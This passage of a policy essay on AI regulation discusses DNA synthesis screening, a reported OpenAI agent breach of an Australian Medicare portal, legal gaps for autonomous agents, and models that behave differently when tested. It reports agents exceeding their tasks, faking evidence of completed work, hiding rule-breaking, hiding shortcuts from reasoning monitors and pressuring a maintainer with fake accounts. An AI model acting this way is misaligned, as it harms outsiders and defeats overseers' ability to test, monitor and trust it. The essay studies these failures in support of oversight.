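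In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for laws to make such screening compulsory (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). AI companies have an obvious interest in a solution that regulates another industry. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would bear much of the cost, also signed the letter.

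Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), researchers demonstrated the danger in 2002 by chemically synthesizing poliovirus, and private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s. The US government then moved slowly from issuing guidance towards attaching conditions to funding.

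The White House issued its current policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains how it works:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They also have to check who their customers are, tell the authorities about suspicious orders and retain their records for eight years or more.
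- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It is much stronger than the self-certification it replaces, but the duty depends on whether the buyer takes federal research money, which has no bearing on how dangerous a sequence is. A privately funded laboratory or an individual can still order from a supplier that does no screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier in the American market.

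### What would make these controls enough

Screening could be the main safeguard only if nearly all suppliers did it, including those abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American market-access rules could spread the practice worldwide, because foreign suppliers would want American customers. This is plausible for large exporters, but not for small suppliers that sell only in their own countries. The UK, the EU and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives.

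The screening would also have to work. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), published by the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets two targets for 2030. More than 80% of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to providers that screen, meeting both targets at their minimum would mean that about 72% of all providers would catch a dangerous order. The remaining 28% would be a serious gap if attackers could find them, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep it unclear which suppliers might let an order through. An attacker who guesses wrong risks being reported to the FBI, so even incomplete screening can deter people.

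Biological design tools make screening harder, because a model might propose a sequence that works like a listed toxin without closely resembling it. Screening tools would have to recognise what a sequence does as well as what it looks like. NTI therefore wants the law to authorise tests against AI-designed sequences.

Screening DNA orders would also work only if attackers lacked good alternatives. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by the journal Science, describes three researchers' concerns about new US rules on synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher, warns that people can modify DNA without ordering it from scratch, and that the rules do not cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that the minimum length for screening leaves a way around the rules. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will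 get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

DNA screening cannot prevent most chemical weapons, because making them requires no DNA. To stop them, governments would have to rely on controls over chemicals, many of which have large civilian markets.

There is still a strong case for acting on materials first, because a DNA supplier can compare a named customer's physical order with a list, which is much easier than judging the purpose of a conversation. But the conditions for relying on materials alone do not hold today, and the American policy will not apply in full for almost another year. A provider that monitors its assistant might notice someone assembling a plan months before any order reaches a supplier, or when the plan involves no order.

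## AI agents that act outside their instructions

An assistant can help build a weapon only if someone wants one, but an AI agent with enough autonomy can take steps its operator never asked for and cause harm that nobody wanted. For example, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching health spending.

### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting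 Service, a portal with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

The data do not seem to have been very sensitive. Mitchell reported in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) that the breach was one of at least four involving Australian government websites, and that OpenAI described it as unintentional.

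OpenAI found the breach by reviewing records of billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security flaws, and staff did not notice the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

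OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response, but there appear to have been no charges. On 10 November, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that, at a press conference that day, Albanese did not directly answer a question about whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically committed an offence.

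### Why product rules would not have applied

Suppose the same agent had broken into a health statistics portal in the EU. The AI Act mainly covers systems that a company supplies on the EU market or puts into service there, and OpenAI had done neither with this agent. *Terms of Reference*, which the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C) wrote for a review of the incident, describes the software as "a non-public OpenAI model". CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) places the breach during training, while Mitchell describes a test run, but the agent was not on sale in either account. The Act can also cover a system abroad if people in the EU use its output, but the portal's owner would have been the agent's target, not a user of its output.

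Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an authority could argue that running an agent on the open internet counts as such testing. But the Act's detailed conditions for these tests concern high-risk systems, so the argument would make little difference unless the agent also had a high-risk purpose.

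Research into medical spending is not a high-risk purpose. Annex III covers software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for health care or benefits, but not software that adds up what those services cost. OpenAI could therefore have sold the agent as a specialised research tool without it being classed as high-risk.

Even high-risk status would have left gaps. The Act's cybersecurity requirement protects an AI system from manipulation by outsiders, but doesn't protect outsiders from the system. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, defined by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that exposed aggregate statistics would probably not qualify, although it would be a useful warning of what the agent might do on a more important website. The EU's separate rules for the most capable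 models do address loss of control.

The answer would be similar in the United States. The agent had no medical purpose, so the FDA could not have treated it as a medical device, and no federal product law requires a general safety check of AI software. California's law for developers of the largest models counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured.

*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in ways the company did not expect. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, also found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a simple hack of a Department of Education website, which failed.

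In the UK, the June run would have fallen outside the remit of all four regulators that might deal with a chat assistant. OpenAI had not made medical claims about the agent, offered it to users or put it in a physical product, and the agent does not seem to have obtained personal data.

### Hacking and data protection law

Hacking laws apply whether or not the software is a product, and whatever its maker sells it for. They come into play once someone has entered a computer system without permission, so they seem to fit this case much better. But legislators wrote them with human hackers in mind, and the basic offences depend on what a person intended:

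| Law | What a prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|
| Australia's Criminal Code | The person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 | The person intended to secure access and knew it was unauthorised |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation |
| EU Directive 2013/40/EU | The person intentionally got past a security measure without the right to do so |

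An engineer who asks an agent to research health spending has none of these intentions. Mills (2026) writes in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that prosecuting OpenAI in the United States would be difficult because prosecutors would need to prove human intent.

A prosecutor could try to attribute the AI agent's conduct to the company. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a company can be treated as intending an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated it. However, the Code first requires conduct by an employee, officer or agent, and "agent" there almost certainly means a person who acts for the company, not a computer program.

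Several Australian experts wanted OpenAI charged anyway, according to the title of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told The Straits Times, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." Walsh is right, but human hackers normally know what they are doing, whereas OpenAI says it did not learn of the breach until August.

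This defence becomes less persuasive with each incident. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article from an Australian law firm, describes OpenAI's disclosure in July that another agent had left its test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that kept running similar tests without better controls would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the next break-in. Even so, its conduct would look more like recklessness or negligence than intention, which the basic access offences require.

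Australia's review of the breach recommended that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit the offence if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended a break-in. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said no one should ever be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

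Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, and a company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures. Companies can draw on years of guidance about anti-bribery procedures, but people agree much less about what counts as a reasonable step for containing an AI agent, so a new offence would probably need its own technical standards. Mills reports that US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the hacking statute to "AI agent operators".

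The American statute also lets some victims sue, but not for the negligent design of software, which is probably the most natural complaint against a company whose agent misbehaves. A victim might still bring an ordinary negligence claim, although it would be hard to put a value on a few file names and some statistics.

Data protection law would have added little in this case. If the agent had copied patient records from a European portal, OpenAI might have had to justify holding them, and a data protection authority could have investigated. But the duty to report a breach, normally within 72 hours of discovering it, falls mainly on the organisation responsible for the data. Services Australia could not report a break-in it had not noticed, and OpenAI, which knew about it, would not clearly have had a duty to report it. The Straits Times suggests that Australia may now extend its own 72-hour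 disclosure rule to AI companies whose products cause a breach.

### How machinery and vehicle law treat autonomy

Some product law does address autonomy. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, most of which applies from January 2027, has a specific rule for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that they use machine learning and their behaviour can change. An example would be a system that keeps learning to recognise people near a robot arm and stops the arm when it detects one. The system's manufacturer always needs an outside assessment, even if it follows harmonised standards. It is somewhat unclear whether the rule covers a model that the manufacturer trains once and never updates, since the model's behaviour doesn't change after sale.

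The Machinery Regulation also prohibits the control system of such a machine from making it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The control system must record data about safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Mobile machines that work without a constant operator, such as some farm vehicles, must let a supervisor monitor and stop them remotely.

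Suppose a robot carries pallets from warehouse shelves to a loading bay. Its manufacturer can mark the permitted area on a floor plan, set a maximum load and speed, and measure how far the robot travels after a stop signal. An inspector can put a dummy in its path to test how it responds. If the robot drives into the car park, it has clearly left its permitted area.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 grades autonomy more explicitly. A car passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road to intervene. The Act distinguishes journeys with a "user-in-charge", who must be ready to take over when the car signals, from journeys without one.

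While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for most driving offences, and the company behind the technology is responsible for the driving. A journey with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle. The law places more duties on organisations as the person in the car does less. The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. It planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

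These laws work because moving pallets and driving are familiar tasks. The authorities know roughly where the machine will operate. Traffic law already defines most driving violations, and human drivers provide a standard for comparison.

### What is missing for a general agent

An agent that can use any software has no equivalent of the warehouse robot's floor plan. The OpenAI agent's task was clear enough, but it did not specify which websites the agent could visit or what it could do there. Researching health spending does not normally involve breaking into a government portal, but nobody setting such a task would think to list everything it excludes.

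AI agents also have no equivalent of the "careful and competent driver" standard. A careful researcher who could not find a figure would phone the agency or report that the figure was missing, and a regulator could have condemned the Medicare breach by that standard. But the same agent may work as both a bookkeeper and a systems administrator, and administrators routinely delete files and change passwords that a bookkeeper should leave alone. A regulator would need a different standard for each job, and would have to know which job the agent was doing.

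Agents also have no equivalent of a number plate to show who operates them. Transluce told Huamani and Burke that it had found rogue activity on other government websites, some of it "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". Duties on an agent's operator are hard to enforce if the owner of a damaged website cannot identify the operator.

Companies can restore some of the missing boundaries by limiting an agent to named systems, capping what it can spend, and requiring a person's approval before it deletes anything. Software that pays refunds of up to €50 from one shop's account would have limits quite close to the warehouse robot's. A legislator could require such limits for all agents, much as machinery law requires a defined task and space. The FDA's proposed grid is a step toward this because it treats independent action as a source of risk, but it covers only medical devices. For general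 agents, the right limits would vary from one business to the next, and customers would lose some of the flexibility they buy agents for.

### Agents that coordinate linked actions

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats agents that together serve an Annex III purpose as a single system. Suppose one agent collects CVs, another puts them into a common format, a third compares them with the job description, and a fourth sends out rejections. The formatting agent might be exempt if sold separately, but here it belongs to a high-risk system because the chain decides which applicants to reject.

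This approach does not help with the Medicare breach, in which the agent also carried out a series of linked actions. The agent was researching medical spending, which is not a listed purpose. It looked for data, tried one government body, failed, and moved on to another. The number of steps, the lack of human approval between them and the range of websites it could reach would not have changed the classification.

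The Commission's approach will also be harder to apply when a customer connects agents from different companies. Each company may have documented a harmless purpose for its own agent. The customer could then become the provider of the combined system under Article 25, possibly without realising it.

### Whether duties on deployers are enough

Agents may not need special rules, because an agent acts through the accounts, tools and permissions that somebody gives it, and the organisation that runs it usually knows best what limits it needs. For example, a hospital knows which records an agent should never open, while the model's developer may not know that the hospital is a customer.

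General law already holds organisations responsible for much of what their software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must also follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If operators expect to pay for damage their agents cause, they have a reason to restrict those agents, and legislators do not have to define autonomy or predict which tasks will be dangerous.

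This argument is convincing for the refund software and for much ordinary office work, where the losses fall on the operator or its customers and somebody soon notices them. It is less convincing for harm to strangers, who cannot sue over a breach they do not know about. Services Australia learned of the break-in only because OpenAI reported it.

The argument also depends on operators being able to tell what their agents are doing. OpenAI was both developer and operator of the agent in June, yet it discovered the breach only through a retrospective review. A small firm that rents an agent would know less about it and be even less likely to find a similar breach. Monitoring and logs would help, but the AI Act requires deployers to monitor and keep logs only for high-risk systems.

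### Australia's change of approach

Before the breach, Australia's policy resembled the UK's. *Keep Australians safe*, a government policy page, describes existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks and leaves each regulator responsible for harms in its own field. In November 2026 the government announced that it would also create an AI safety regulator, with mandatory standards for companies that develop frontier AI, the government's term for the most advanced models. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

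According to ABC News, these companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly tell the government about incidents such as "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Information Age reports that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models.

Standards like these could have covered the June run, because they would apply during development, whatever the agent was for. They would also have required OpenAI to report the breach much sooner, though it would still have had to find the breach first. But the standards are for frontier developers that want to operate in Australia. If an ordinary business gave a less advanced model too many permissions and the model broke into the same portal, the new rules might not apply to anyone involved.

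## Models that behave differently when tested

OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare breach because its agent had left records of its actions. An AI system is harder to regulate if it misreports its work or behaves well only when someone is testing it. Consumer law has long dealt with false claims to customers, and parts of it apply to AI that misleads users. Misleading an assessor is a more serious problem for product law, because one wrong test result can affect everyone who later uses the product.

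### False reports to users

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents went beyond their tasks, deceived the people running them, or both, according to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as evidence that it had finished the job. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened its stated margin of error so that its result would look less suspicious.

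Such behaviour can occur in ordinary settings. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent built from an official Google tutorial. When a tool returned something unexpected, the model broke an explicit rule and hid this from the user, although it had identified a way to comply in its written reasoning.

Suppose an AI tax assistant tells a customer that it has checked every figure against her bank statements, and it hasn't. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from giving consumers false information that is likely to change a decision about a purchase, payment or contract. An authority does not have to prove that the trader meant to mislead. The US Federal Trade Commission has a similar power over misleading claims that matter to consumers.

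These rules fit a shop's chatbot that invents a discount. They fit the tax assistant less well, because its false report affects a tax return rather than a purchase. The customer could still argue that the report kept her paying for the subscription. The EU directive also protects only consumers, while many customers for AI agents are businesses.

The AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the recitals, the provider need not have intended the harm. A chatbot that pressured a lonely user into giving away his savings might be covered. The tax assistant probably would not be, because the harm may be small and a false report that nobody designed is hard to call a purposeful technique.

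The Act requires disclosure that a system is an AI, which helps people who might mistake a chatbot for a human adviser. The tax assistant could comply with that rule and still misreport its work.

### When more testing does not help

Conformity assessment infers how a product will behave in ordinary use from how it behaves in tests. This inference fails if the product can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behaves differently in each.

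Suppose an agent hides a mistake in 1% of ordinary jobs, but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. An assessor who runs 1,000 tests should expect to find about two hidden mistakes instead of ten, and would estimate the rate at 0.2%. Running 10,000 tests would make the assessor more confident in the same wrong figure. To get a more accurate estimate, the assessor would need tests that are harder for the agent to recognise.

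### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Product law has dealt with this problem before. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. Laboratories ran these tests on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds, and nobody needed to steer. The software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

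EU law already banned this. Regulation 715/2007 defines a "defeat device" as an element of design that meets two conditions:

- It senses temperature, speed or any other parameter in order to switch or adjust part of the emission control system.
- It makes the system less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use.

The regulation makes a few exceptions, including for devices needed to protect the engine from damage or accidents and to keep the car safe to drive.

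The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2020, in a case that arose from a French criminal investigation of a carmaker, that software in an engine's control unit can be a defeat device. The ban covers software that improves emission control during approval tests in order to win approval, even if the same improvement sometimes occurs on the road. The court also rejected protecting the engine from clogging and ageing as a justification, because the exception for engine protection covers only sudden damage that makes driving dangerous.

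In July 2022, the court went further in cases about software that Volkswagen had used to replace the original cheat. The new software ran the emission controls fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33°C. The court treated it as a defeat device even though it was not designed to detect tests, because much of Europe is often colder than 15°C. The court added that a carmaker cannot justify such a device as engine protection if the device would be active for most of the year.

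### Why the ban does not fit a trained model

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code that made cars behave differently during emissions tests, and investigators could find that code. A language model can learn to behave differently when tested without its developer intending this or knowing about it. Training adjusts billions of numbers to make the model score well, and the training data include many examples of exams, puzzles and discussions of AI testing. The model can learn from these what a test looks like and to respond differently to one.

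The definition of a defeat device would therefore be hard to apply to a model. The temperature cases are a closer match than the original fraud, because they concerned a gap between test conditions and normal use, whether or not the carmaker had programmed the software to detect a test. But someone had still designed that software to respond to temperature. In a language model, an authority might be unable to identify any "element of design" that makes it behave differently when tested, or anyone who chose it.

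The AI Act has no ban on defeat devices, but it requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, whatever the provider intended. A hiring system that ranked applicants fairly only when it recognised an audit would probably breach this duty. The Act also penalises providers that give misleading information to authorities or notified bodies, but a provider that honestly reports its test results does not break this rule, even if the results are misleading. The duty to perform consistently is adequate for the hiring system, but an authority may have no good way to discover the breach.

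### Evidence that models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models. Given one random example from a test and one from real use, it would have rated the first as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human baseline.

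That study measured whether models recognise tests, but not how recognition affects their behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025) examined that effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests. But they also found causal evidence that a model took fewer covert actions when its reasoning identified the situation as a test than when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, in which case the improvement would not carry over fully to ordinary use.

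A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, the UK's AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

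In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in a simulated copy. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly.

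Given this finding, a developer can't justify dismissing a bad test result on the grounds that the model had classified the scenario as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such results as important evidence, since a model may classify real people as fake too. The advice is sound. Like the court's approach to carmakers, it focuses on what the product does and gives little weight to the explanation.

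According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better in this investigation, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models' greater awareness of being tested. A notified body with less access and expertise than these organisations would struggle to settle the question.

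### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and assessors read this text for signs of cheating. How useful the text is depends partly on how the developer trained the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) illustrates this with a mistake at Google.

During training, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Google penalised shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly. In one run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

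*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. An auditor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving.

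Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty had reduced them in the other one. Google cites the mistake as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Like Google, Anthropic has made this kind of mistake. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the exposure of reasoning to "grading pressure" among the problems the company disclosed in August 2026.

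### What an outside assessor could conclude

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour, partly because they probably had no strong abilities that they could hide. It acknowledged as a limitation that the models might recognise evaluations more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

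METR's reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and that reason will lose force as models improve. This is a much weaker finding than a pressure cooker's certificate, which a notified body issues because it has evidence that the design is safe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already found that some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident, partly because models could recognise when they were being tested. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but suspected that some bad behaviour had gone undetected and urged deeper study of models' ability to recognise tests.

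The reviewers' position was weak too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even this limited access made a difference, because examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

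Giving an assessor more access does not always give the public more evidence. METR saw far more inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addressed a different question, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Notified bodies also keep trade secrets confidential, but they can refuse a certificate, while METR can only publish its opinion.

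### Reasons for doubt

Several of these findings are easy to overstate. Recognising a test is not in itself deceptive. A learner driver knows when an examiner is in the car, and the examiner still finds out something about the driver's ability. Many AI tests are so artificial that even an unsophisticated model could identify them. A line such as "this may be a test" in a model's reasoning might also be a common phrase from its training data, with no effect on what the model does next.

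Google's figures come from one small training run that was not part of any production model. They show what can happen after a particular error, not how often Gemini users encounter hidden shortcuts. The run is also not evidence that the model intended to conceal anything, because the penalty alone could have removed the incriminating words.

Rates of cheating need similar care, because a high percentage on very hard tasks may partly reflect how rarely agents complete them honestly. METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks. Suppose an agent attempts such a task 100 times, succeeds honestly 21 times and cheats four times. Cheating then accounts for 16% of its 25 successes. If a better agent succeeded honestly 96 times and still cheated four times, the figure would fall to 4%.

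In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

These are good reasons not to assume that current models are plotting against their testers. They are less reassuring about conformity assessment, which needs test results to predict behaviour in use, whatever causes the two to differ. The study by OpenAI and Apollo is the hardest to dismiss because it found an effect on behaviour, not just that models can recognise tests. The recent improvement has two possible explanations, as in the dispute between AISI and Anthropic, and ordinary test scores cannot distinguish between them.

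### Whether monitoring after sale repairs the problem

Researchers from West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions in normal use. They drove diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment attached to the exhaust, and their results, published in 2014, showed emissions far above the laboratory figures. The EU added on-road tests to its approval procedure from 2017. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to check cars already on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

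The AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. For some tasks, this could work almost as well as the exhaust measurements. If a coding agent reports that its program passes every test, the customer can rerun the tests. An employer can give a sample of applications to human recruiters and compare their rankings with the software's.

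Other failures are harder to measure. The tax assistant's claim to have checked the bank statements looks the same whether it is true or false, so someone would have to repeat the work to find out. An agent that misbehaves once in 100,000 jobs could also pass many spot checks, whereas a car with a defeat device pollutes on nearly every trip, so a few drives are enough to reveal it.

Few companies that sell a hiring tool or a medical app could search for past incidents on the scale that Anthropic did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged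 9.2 million of them, which its model Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Monitors also rely heavily on the written reasoning that Google's mistake made less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, according to the institute's pre-release tests.

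When Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation, it often went ahead with the attack. Constant monitoring might still improve behaviour if models act better whenever they detect scrutiny, but this result is a reason not to rely on it.

Monitoring is therefore most useful for failures that are frequent, easy to verify and correctable. The FDA's idea of accepting less evidence before sale in return for closer monitoring would suit such failures, but not rare or hidden ones. The AI Act's monitoring duty would not apply to a general assistant outside the high-risk class.

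Some of the best evidence comes from training, before the product exists. Google discovered the effect of its mistake by comparing the beginning of a training run with the end and with a similar run. An assessor who tested only the finished model could not have made either comparison. The AI Act lets a notified body examine training data and, if other methods are not enough, the model itself. But most providers of Annex III systems can assess themselves, so no outside body would normally ask for the training records.

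## EU rules triggered by what a model can do

Some developers must answer an authority's questions about how they trained a model, whatever use they sell it for. Chapter V of the AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models. Stricter duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which is determined mainly by a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it. In July 2026 legislators added another rule triggered by capability, a ban on systems that readily produce certain sexual images.

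### Which models pose systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. The model may have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or the Commission may designate it because it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its *AI Scientific Panel*, a group of 60 independent experts.

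The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that providers should know before they finish developing the model, because training on this scale takes a lot of planning.

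A provider can contest the presumption, but it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The Commission designates models using the seven criteria in Annex XIII, the European Union's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). It considers the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. It also considers the model's types of input and output, including biological sequences, and its test results, autonomy and access to tools. The remaining criteria are the numbers of business customers and registered users. These are poor measures of capability, since a mediocre model can be popular, but they help show how far a fault could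 spread.

The threshold is a rule of thumb, like the bar-litre figure for pressure equipment. Legislators overrode that figure for all pressure cookers, whereas Article 51 lets the Commission override the threshold for individual models.

### The arithmetic for two models

Engineers often estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

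Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, both released in 2024, fall on opposite sides of the line:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Compared with the threshold | Nearly four times | About a third |

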